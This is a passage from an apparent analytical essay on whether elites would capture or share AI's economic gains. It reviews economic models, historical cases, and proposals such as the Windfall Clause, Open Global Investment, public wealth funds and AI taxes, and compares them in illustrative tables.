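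These losses could also reinforce each other. People who lost their jobs would have less money to fund newspapers and parties, so they would have less influence over the laws that determine their income. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a hostile machine.

Elites could also lose power to AI, even if they capture its gains. Suppose the head of a company overrules her AI managers whenever she dislikes their advice, and this reduces the company's annual output by 5%. A competitor who always follows the advice would grow faster and eventually take her customers. To keep their wealth, owners might therefore stop making the decisions that were supposed to make ownership valuable, and lose most of the power that came with it.

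Bell and Korinek (2024) argue in *AI's economic peril to democracy* that inequality weakens democracy by increasing elite influence, corruption and public discontent, and that a weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality. For example, suppose AI owners earn $1 trillion a year and pay 40% of it in tax. If they spend $10 billion on campaigns that cut the rate to 35%, they save $50 billion a year, which could fund a larger campaign next time. A sudden loss of jobs could speed up this cycle because it would enrich owners while everyone else lost income.

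Bell and Korinek don't think the cycle is inevitable. They recommend stronger unions, competition law, limits on the influence of money in politics, and AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. But most of these remedies need support from a government that still answers to the public, so they would be much easier to introduce early.

Capture could also hurt the people who attempt it. In *The political-economic risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AI concentrates the economy, breaks democratic institutions and damages society so badly that human productivity collapses. He thinks the expected growth boom might then never happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. If unrest stopped the construction of data centres,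 for instance, people would regain some leverage. That gives owners a reason to share, but only until machines can build and defend the data centres.

### Choosing which AI to build

Elites can influence which version of a technology people develop, as well as accept or refuse it. Acemoglu argues that when a new technology threatens a ruling group, the group may adopt a less productive version that is safer for itself.

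His formula compares the present with a future in which the elite might lose power. If the elite refuses the technology, it receives C every year. If it accepts, it receives A while it holds power and B if it loses power. In his simplified case, the danger comes only once, immediately after adoption. With p as the chance of losing power and β again as the discount factor, accepting is worth

A + β[(1−p)A + pB]/(1−β).

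The following figures are an added illustration, with β at 0.9 and an income of 5 after losing power.

| Elite's choice | Yearly income while in power | Chance of losing power | Total value to the elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse AI | 10 | 0% | 100 |
| Allow AI that anyone can use and improve | 20 | 80% | 92 |
| Allow only AI that the elite controls | 15 | 10% | 141 |

If the elite had to choose between open AI and none, it would block the technology. But it can also choose a controlled version, so it allows AI and captures the gains. If elites stopped trying to block AI, then, that wouldn't show they had decided to share it, because they might have found a version that suited them better. Acemoglu mentions Egypt, where generals became business owners, as an example of an elite taking over new economic roles.

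Companies can also choose between AI that replaces workers and AI that makes them more productive. Acemoglu attributes roughly 50–70% of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to the uneven effects of automation on different groups of workers. He thinks this automation was partly a choice, influenced by the interests and beliefs of business and technology leaders. Some of it may even have lowered total output, because a company's owner could gain by replacing a worker with a slightly worse machine to avoid paying a high wage.

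Research on tools that help workers can therefore preserve some of workers' leverage for a while, but not indefinitely if AI becomes able to do nearly every job better without them. A hospital may buy software that helps its doctors, then replace the doctors when a later version can do the work without them.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI can strengthen a government against its own people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

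It was harder to test whether the technology worked, because the places that bought it were often those that expected trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, since people are more likely to gather and protest in some conditions than in others. In areas that had invested more in facial recognition, the same weather led to less unrest than elsewhere. This is better evidence than a fall in protests after the cameras arrived, though the areas could still have differed in other ways, such as how many police they had. The unrest data also came from news reports, so better censorship could make protests seem rarer than they were.

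The contracts also helped the companies, which produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than they had before, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other, at least in this industry. A government doesn't always have to choose between new technology and control, although the tsars thought they had to with railways.

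The study doesn't show that AI can make a government safe from revolt. Facial recognition helped officials identify people, but the officials and police were still human, and most of the economy still depended on human work. In November 2022, after the period the study covers, protests against pandemic restrictions spread across several Chinese cities. The government soon dropped most of those restrictions, so people evidently still had some leverage.

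### Who would still want customers?

Owners might share the gains because they need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines this in a model where a few owners, called oligarchs, control government policy. Everyone buys goods in the same order, from necessities to luxuries, as they can afford them. Modern production needs skilled employees, who form a middle class. AI replaces those employees, so only low-paid basic work is left and some luxury producers lose their customers.

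Oligarchs then favor different policies depending on what they sell. A food producer can sell to everyone even if wages are low, so he wants AI and no redistribution. One who sells holidays may want a basic income so that people can afford them. If the government can't collect enough tax to pay for a basic income, he may prefer to block AI and keep the middle class employed.

Suppose each worker earns $100, and each good costs $10 to buy and $5 to make. Without redistribution, a worker can buy the first ten goods. The next table, based on Saint-Paul's equations, illustrates how a tax on profits could fund a basic income.

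| Tax on profits | Basic income per worker | Goods each worker buys | Owners' combined profit per worker after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 10 | $50 |
| 33% | $20 | 12 | $40 |
| 75% | $60 | 16 | $20 |

The producer of the 12th good wants a 33% tax, because he can't sell anything without it. The producer of the 16th wants 75%. But owners as a group lose from any redistribution. If they give a worker another $10, the worker spends it on a good that costs $5 to make, so the owners get back only $5 in profit.

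The result therefore depends on how the oligarchs make decisions. A luxury producer who controls policy may introduce a generous basic income. If the oligarchs compete by lobbying, the policy that gives them the highest combined profit wins, and redistribution falls to zero because food producers, who already have every worker as a customer, can outbid the luxury producers.

In Saint-Paul's model, lobbyists keep AI out if they think the government will tax its profits heavily enough afterwards. This makes it less likely that elites will both allow AI and share its gains, because owners may support AI only when they don't expect to have to share.

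The model leaves workers with some income from basic labour and omits the owners' own spending. In a fully automated economy, owners wouldn't need mass consumers. They could use their machines to build spacecraft, defend their property or make things for each other. Giving people money to buy products can benefit one seller when others pay most of the cost, but it can't enrich all the sellers together.

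### Voters and courts before the change

*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people still have leverage while AI is being built, because they will be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Courts can also still rely on human officials and police to enforce their decisions against an AI company. A democracy could therefore settle how to share the gains before its voters become economically unnecessary.

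Scott Alexander thinks government action is quite likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he suggests that voters tolerate great fortunes today partly because capitalism makes the economy grow, and that they may be less tolerant of immortal plutocrats who do no work. If taxes kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate, the largest fortunes would slowly shrink as a share of total wealth.

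He also suggests checking whether AI systems would obey their parent company or the government if the two were in dispute. Officials could probably get a company to change its systems' instructions on this now, whereas later those instructions might determine who rules. But instructing every system to obey the government would only change who could capture the gains, unless courts and voters could still control the government.

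Voters may act earlier than governments expect. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which examines AI politics in 33 parliaments, notes that citizens have views on the pace and direction of technological change as well as on compensation for lost jobs. They could demand limits on how companies use AI before there is mass unemployment.

However, voters may not demand redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research that links exposure to automation with hostility towards outsiders and votes for right-wing populist parties, which often don't support broader welfare payments. A voter who fears losing her job might support a politician who promises to bring factories back or reduce immigration, but neither promise would give her a claim on AI profits. So voters' power before the change only partly answers the capture objection.

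People might find other forms of leverage. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people bargain collectively with AI companies over the information those companies want from them. A single doctor's notes may be worth little, but 100,000 doctors could withhold enough to matter. Bargaining would work best before companies had trained on the information, since it's hard to withdraw what a system has already learned. It would also stop working if AI could produce better information itself.

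### A small share and a few generous owners

Even if elites captured the gains, other people needn't be poor, because supporting them would take only a small share of a much larger economy. Alexander counts private charity as well as redistribution, and charity wouldn't require most owners to be generous. If output grew a thousandfold and altruists received 1% of it, they would have ten times today's world output each year. Half of that would provide everyone on Earth with about five times today's average income.

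For mass poverty to continue in such a world, nearly all owners would have to be selfish, or somebody would have to stop the generous ones from giving. The second possibility is more worrying. According to Acemoglu, the nineteenth-century Habsburg official Friedrich von Gentz said the regime didn't want the masses to become well-off and independent, and asked, "How could we otherwise rule over them?" A ruler who thinks this way might ban a foreign charity from giving people money, however little it cost him. Automated police could make him less afraid of prosperous subjects, but he might still want them to depend on him.

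Companies can also weaken their promises to share profits before the profits arrive. OpenAI originally capped some investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. An investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $100 billion, even if the investment earned $10 trillion. When the company reorganised in 2025, it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter. That stake could still be worth an enormous amount, but the public's claim on the most extreme profits became much smaller as those profits began to seem more plausible.

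Small payments could grow large if people invested them. In Alexander's example, someone receives a basic income of $50,000 in a year when investments grow a thousandfold. If she invested half of it, she would have $25 million a year later, without any further generosity from the owners. But the example assumes that she can buy the same investments as the owners, and that nobody changes the rules afterward.

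### Rivals who need allies

Elites compete with each other, and those who are losing may look for public support. Suppose two groups of AI companies back different candidates for president. If one candidate promises everyone $20,000 a year, the other has a reason to promise $25,000. This competition could produce a generous payment even if neither group cared about the public.

American history offers some support for this hope. By the late nineteenth century, firms such as Standard Oil and Carnegie Steel dominated their industries and were gaining political power. Acemoglu describes how power then shifted away from them during the Progressive Era, which brought laws against monopolies, a federal income tax and more room for workers to bargain. But those companies needed millions of workers, which gave reformers leverage that future reformers might lack.

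In thirteenth- and fourteenth-century Venice, a few patrician families used their growing wealth to monopolise politics, which damaged the openness that had made the city prosperous. Rivalry between the families didn't stop them from excluding everyone else. AI owners could do the same by agreeing to compete for customers but not for public support.

Rivalry protects the public best when ordinary people can decide who wins, as in elections, because rivals then need their votes. If automated armies determine who controls the government, a rival gains more by buying another factory than by winning over another million people. A balance between several strong groups could still help, as Alexander suggests, because no single group could easily overthrow the government. That would protect existing democratic institutions, but it probably wouldn't create them in a country that had none.

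### Comfort without power

An elite could share the gains from AI broadly and still keep all the important decisions for itself, which would be capture. Everyone might have a large home, excellent medical care and an income several times today's, while a few owners chose the laws and controlled the army.

Oman came closer to this combination than most countries. Sultan Qaboos ruled as an absolute monarch for almost 50 years while his subjects' health improved enormously. Better hospitals mattered a great deal to parents whose children survived, no matter who built them. Someone who cares mainly about living standards could reasonably prefer such a government to a poor democracy.

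But people without a say can't do much if the government changes its mind. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the owners will cut off the public's income. The income then has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. If citizens could prevent nine out of ten of these cuts, those chances would rise to about 90% and 61%. The difference would matter even more if AI let people live for centuries.

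The ability to leave might partly replace the ability to vote. Alexander imagines plutocrats who rule different planets and compete for settlers by offering better conditions, so a bad ruler would lose subjects to a better one. But this works only if rulers want subjects and let them leave, and a ruler with machines to do all the work might want subjects only for company or prestige.

A lasting say in society's decisions would also matter to people whose comfort was secure. A rich society would still have to decide who may have children and how many, which parts of the Earth to preserve, and what rights to give new kinds of minds. If the machines' owners decided these questions, their decisions could last as long as the machines did.

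## Proposals for sharing the gains, tested as bargains

A scheme for sharing the gains from AI can give people an income, a say over the machines that produce it, or both. Its chances of success depend on what elites keep, what everyone else gets, when the transfer happens and who could later revoke it.

### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could promise to share extreme profits before anybody knows who will earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which a company agrees to donate part of any profit that reaches a substantial fraction of world output. Its illustrative scale sets donation rates by profit bracket, like an income tax.

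| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found that no company had ever reached 1%. In one of their examples, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. Divided among ten billion people, that would be $49 each.

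The payments become large only if one company takes over much of the economy. A company whose profit equalled half of world output would donate 21.8% of world output and keep 28.2%. Ten equal companies with the same total profit would donate 8.1% of world output between them, and a hundred would donate only 0.4%. The hundred companies' owners would be just as rich as a group, but the public would receive almost nothing. Lower brackets would fix this, but they would also make companies less willing to sign.

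A company that thinks a windfall unlikely would expect signing a windfall clause to cost it little. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law therefore lets directors sign, since the low expected cost fits their duty to act in the company's interests. In return, the company might recruit researchers more easily and face less risk of heavy taxes or seizure. The paper cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one.

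But the company would sign while a windfall was a remote possibility and pay after it had become one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues want small payments to start earlier, partly so that the company can't later claim in court that it never meant to be bound. This helps only while courts can enforce judgments against the company. The company could also postpone its donations for years by spending its revenue on new models and reporting little profit.

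None of the company offers described later in this section is a signed Windfall Clause. OpenAI's abandoned cap on investors' returns resembled one in that it applied only to extreme profits.

### Open Global Investment

People all over the world could instead buy shares in the companies that build AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a system in which private companies develop AI under government rules and sell shares to individuals, funds and foreign governments. Some shares might carry one vote, others ten, and the founders' shares 1,000. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. The companies could spread their data centres across several countries to make seizure harder.

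This would be an attractive bargain for elites. Founders would keep their shares, and investors whose other assets were about to lose value could buy into AI. A rival government could profit from a foreign company's success, which would give it less reason to race against the company or attack it. Bostrom thinks the present system already approximates his model, so elites wouldn't have to create a new institution in a hurry. Anthropic's stock market listing, more than a year after his paper, was a step toward that model, although its founders kept a majority of the votes.

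The public would get much less, because people would have to buy their shares at a price that already included any enormous growth investors expected. Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92. If the United States nationalised AI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient for ownership of AI would be 0.96, because the other 95.8% of humanity would own none of it.

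Bostrom's model is more equal by this measure, but many people might get nothing under either system. In a world of 1,000 people, nationalisation would give equal stakes to the 42 Americans. If ownership under Bostrom's model followed the present distribution of wealth, the ten richest people would own almost half of the shares. People without savings would own none unless a government, pension fund or charity bought some for them. Compared with Bostrom's model, nationalisation would be far better for a poor American but worse for a middle-class German.

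Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected to rewarding AI companies' founders and early investors. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because he didn't want to add to the risk of an existential catastrophe. By the time he wrote, the company was planning to raise money at $170 billion. Dai thinks the people who took such opportunities made civilisation's prospects worse, so he finds it hard to accept a system that gives them extra wealth or influence over the future.

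Bostrom replied that these people had invested their time and money under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their rewards afterwards. He thought giving or withholding moral praise might be a better response to what they had done. His model would also allow higher taxes on extreme fortunes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, which would raise $900 billion from someone who gained $10 trillion. He would rule out only rates approaching 100%.

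The reply is reasonable for people who have already invested, but Dai also worried about incentives. If society promises to protect any fortune made from a dangerous technology, more people will want to build it. The promise also limits what voters can do later. Founders would accept Bostrom's model largely because it protects them from seizure, and they could use the same protection to fight a high tax that most people want.

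Another reader pointed out that the people who direct an AI company can benefit in ways that other shareholders don't. For example, they might build a superintelligent system that served them first. A small shareholder would then receive a dividend but have no influence over the company's most important product.

### Income and control

Two people can receive the same income from AI but have very different amounts of power over it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces their income.

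Philanthropy gives people no control over what they receive, because it depends on the owners' goodwill. People who receive a tax-funded universal basic income can influence it only by voting. A public wealth fund owns shares, so it can vote at company meetings and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps finance public services. Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly and receives the dividends without going through the state.

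Suppose each of these public schemes pays $1,000 a month, and a government wants to halve the payment. If the scheme is a basic income, the government could simply cut it. If it is a public fund, the government could divert the dividends. If citizens own the shares themselves, the government would need to tax or confiscate them, which would be more conspicuous.

Trammell and Ho accept that an active, democratically run public fund could sometimes give citizens more influence over companies than shares of their own. A fund with 20% of a company's votes could cast them together, while 300 million people who held the same 20% might not vote at all. Shares owned by individuals might also carry no votes.

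Trammell and Ho also consider a more extreme arrangement, in which each citizen owns some of the machines and has a device that can shut them down. People could then withhold capital much as striking workers withhold labour. But millions of these devices would create many opportunities for accidents, theft and blackmail, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the risks could be immense.

Control may matter less if governments keep supporting people they don't need. Rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't value highly, which suggests that such payments needn't collapse. However, elderly people can vote, and most taxpayers expect to grow old themselves, whereas owners of a fully automated economy wouldn't expect ever to need a basic income.

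A government could also give people cash and let them decide whether to buy capital. Trammell and Ho suggest that many people would save too little, and that concentrated ownership could endanger everybody. But a grant of capital that people can sell has the same problem. Someone might sell a $50,000 stake to pay off a debt, and if the shares then rose a thousandfold in value, the buyer would have $50 million. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't be able to transfer these holdings or accumulate other people's.

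### Taxes while people still build AI

All of these payments need a source of money or shares, and the best source may change as AI improves. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a period in which AI replaces some workers but still needs others to build it. The wages of replaceable workers fall because they compete with AI that keeps getting cheaper, while the wages of AI builders rise faster than total output. Other workers gain in line with output, so Jackson and Kanik leave them out of their tax calculations.

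If AI companies compete, a tax on the builders' wages can fully compensate the replaceable workers. The rate depends on how much the government wants to share. With two groups of equal size and equal initial wages, the model's equations give the following results.

| AI productivity (adoption begins at 1) | Tax on AI builders that restores other workers' old wages | Tax that gives both groups equal incomes |
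|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 22% | 44% |
| 100 | 9% | 49.5% |

Protecting people from losses eventually gets easier, because the builders' wages keep growing while other workers can lose at most their old wage. Sharing the gains equally, however, requires an ever higher tax. An elite that promised only to leave no worker worse off would therefore be offering a shrinking share of what it had.

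A monopolist would restrict the supply of AI to keep its price high. Wages would change less and output would grow more slowly than under competition, and the monopolist would take some of the gains as profit. In the next table, each group of workers earns 50 units before AI.

| AI productivity | Loss to replaceable workers | Gain to AI builders | Monopolist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
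| 4 | 15.3 | 22.1 | 11.8 |
| 9 | 23.2 | 43.1 | 29.4 |

In the first two rows, even a tax that took nearly all the profit couldn't compensate the replaceable workers, so the government would have to tax the AI builders too. Jackson and Kanik find that a profit tax is enough by itself only when productivity exceeds about 5.9 in this example. A tax on the builders alone would be enough throughout, though they could reasonably object that the monopolist paid nothing.

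The monopolist gets less protection than the workers in this scheme. Jackson and Kanik require that no group of workers end up worse off than before, but only that the monopolist's profit not become negative. So their result isn't a full Pareto improvement, and a monopolist with a veto might refuse it. Workers would do best if the government forced the price of AI down to the competitive level, which would eliminate the monopoly profit.

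The model also assumes that taxes don't make anyone work less and that people can't move abroad to avoid them. AI researchers are among the workers most able to move. A country that taxed them heavily might therefore collect less than the amounts in the tables.

### Taxes after machines do the work

If AI could also do the builders' jobs, a government would have no high wages left to tax. Growiec and colleagues study what income would be left to tax in an economy where AI does all the essential work and follows human wishes. They assume that production needs both physical machines and thinking. Software can run on any suitable computer, so thinking becomes plentiful while computers and robots remain scarce. Over time, the owners of computers and robots receive nearly all income, and the shares going to wages and AI software shrink towards zero.

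This makes a tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, a poor basis for a permanent bargain. Suppose that, of an economy's 100 units of income, 20 come from software and 40 from machines. A 30% tax on software income would raise 6 units. If output grew to 10,000 units and software's share fell to 1%, the same tax would raise 30 units, or 0.3% of output. If nearly all the remaining income came from machines, a 30% tax on it would raise almost 3,000.

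Growiec and colleagues favour either universal basic capital or a basic income funded by taxes on capital. The two could distribute income equally well, but under a basic income, owners would keep their machines and could move them abroad, hide their value or lobby for the payment to grow slowly. Suppose a basic income starts at 30% of income from capital and grows by 2% a year, while income from capital grows by 20%. After 20 years, the basic income would be 49% larger but would have fallen to just over 1% of income from capital. Linking the payment to income from capital would prevent this, as long as nobody removed the link.

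Some taxes would be harder to avoid. A government could sell permits to build computers and robots, collecting the money before the owners had the machines, and distribute the revenue. It could also tax land, which nobody can move abroad, but natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, so a land tax might raise too little for a long time. A tax on consumption would miss owners who used nearly all their output to build more machines.

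The analysis leaves out people's preferences and how markets work, so it can't establish how much elites would accept. But it suggests that they would have to give up something that mattered. A bargain that taxed software but not machines could look generous when signed and be worth very little later.

### What companies and billionaires have offered

Elites have described many ways to share AI's gains but have transferred very little so far. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, proposed a public wealth fund and social programmes that could respond quickly to job losses, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). It also suggested dividends for citizens and taxes on automated labour. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called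 the proposals a starting point, not a prescription.

Anthropic had suggested similar ideas in October 2025. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political economist Andrew Hall (2026) lists sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power and a programme to help workers displaced by automation. The programme resembles existing American aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

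In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argued that billionaires should support a well-designed tax on AI wealth because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", as Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports. This is a bargaining argument, since it compares a moderate tax with what would happen if the rich refused one. A billionaire who expected to keep 70% of his fortune under Amodei's tax and 40% under the mob's should support Amodei's. But the argument works only while voters can impose the harsher tax. A billionaire who expected automated police and a friendly government to protect him might prefer to wait.

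Other billionaires have suggested plans that would cost them less. In May, Jeff Bezos said the poorer half of American earners should pay no federal income tax. That would help a teacher who still had a job, but not someone who no longer had wages to tax. Musk called for the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income". Altman proposed giving people access to computing power instead of a fixed cash payment. This access could be worth a great deal if computers end up earning a large share of all income and the company running them can't cut people off.

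These are all statements, and making them required little sacrifice. Lobbying for a particular tax bill would be better evidence, because a bill would set a rate and a date. The lobbying described earlier mostly concerned safety rules and elections, so it shows little about which taxes the companies would accept.

Actual transfers are even better evidence. Axios reports that OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million in May, less than $1 per American, to help workers and communities cope with disruption and to test ways of sharing AI's gains. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares, and Musk has promised SpaceX shares. These could become much more valuable, but they remain promises until someone else owns them.

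Such a fund would depend heavily on growth. Altman later proposed giving the US government a 5% stake in AI companies. If that stake were worth $800 billion, it would come to about $2,350 per American, and paying out 5% of its value every year would give each person about $118. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take 50% would provide about $1,180 a year. For the yearly payment to reach $59,000, the companies' value would have to grow 500-fold under Altman's plan and 50-fold under Sanders's.

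A large enough boom could therefore make even a 5% stake generous to Americans. The stake would give nothing to the other 96% of humanity unless their governments had bought shares or Americans chose to share. The Windfall Clause is less likely to pay out, but its donations could go to people anywhere.

### How the public might respond

The public may not accept an offer that companies design by themselves. Hall argues that lasting social contracts usually come from conflict between groups with power. The New Deal, for example, followed strikes and pressure from more radical movements. He compares the AI companies' plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. If many people lose their jobs, he expects them to demand much more than a wealth fund and a shorter working week, possibly including bans on AI in some industries.

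In May 2026, Hall found little sign of such a backlash. In a Fox News poll the month before, no more than 1% of Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. State legislators had proposed many AI bills, but those about work mostly dealt with issues such as employee monitoring. Hall predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He admits that the two-point threshold is a guess, based on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment.

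Most Americans support sharing AI's gains when pollsters ask them directly. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69% of 1,690 American adults surveyed in June supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% when the question mentioned that Sanders backed the idea, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026). JUST Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* describes a separate poll in which almost two-thirds wanted a financial share of that wealth.

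These answers don't contradict Hall's finding, because someone can support a policy without caring enough to vote for it. Support also looks weaker when people can choose among several policies. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* reports that 39.9% of adults selected a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for everyone, while 37.3% selected free retraining. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. In another poll, workers preferred help with the transition over a cheque (Fortune, 2026). But they may have been thinking about changing jobs, and retraining would help little if AI could do every job.

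Hall wants AI companies to focus on measuring job losses for now and leave the design of the social contract to the people affected. But those people might have much less leverage by the time the losses are obvious. He partly answers this by suggesting commitments that take effect automatically, such as a promise to share profits if unemployment reaches a certain level. The public could secure such a promise early, before anyone knows whether mass unemployment will happen.

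A promise triggered by the unemployment rate might never take effect. Hall cites a survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 and 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly, because many people would leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed. A trigger based on the share of national income that goes to wages would reflect more of the lost work.

### The schemes compared

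The ratings in this table are judgements based on the terms described above. Better terms, especially on the size of the public's share, could change some of them.

| Scheme | What elites keep | What everyone else gets | When the transfer happens | Who could revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Most: over half of even the largest profits | Little, unless a few companies dominate the economy | Late: after the windfall | A company too powerful for the courts |
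| Open Global Investment | Nearly all, with protection against seizure | Little for people without savings, apart from taxes | Early, for those who can buy | The host government, with difficulty |
| Cash funded by capital taxes | Ownership and most control | Potentially a lot of income, but little control | Late: as owners earn income | Any later government, easily |
| Public wealth fund | The shares they don't hand over | Potentially a lot, with control through the state | Early, if the fund gets shares now | A government that diverts the money, or owners who dilute the fund |
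| Capital grants | The shares they don't hand over | Potentially a lot, with some direct control | Early, if people get shares now | A government or company, with more difficulty |
| Profit tax plus a tax on AI builders | Part of their profits and higher wages | At least their old wages | During the transition | Any later government, easily |
| Company and billionaire offers so far | Nearly all | Very little at current prices | Mostly in the future | The donors, until they hand over the assets |
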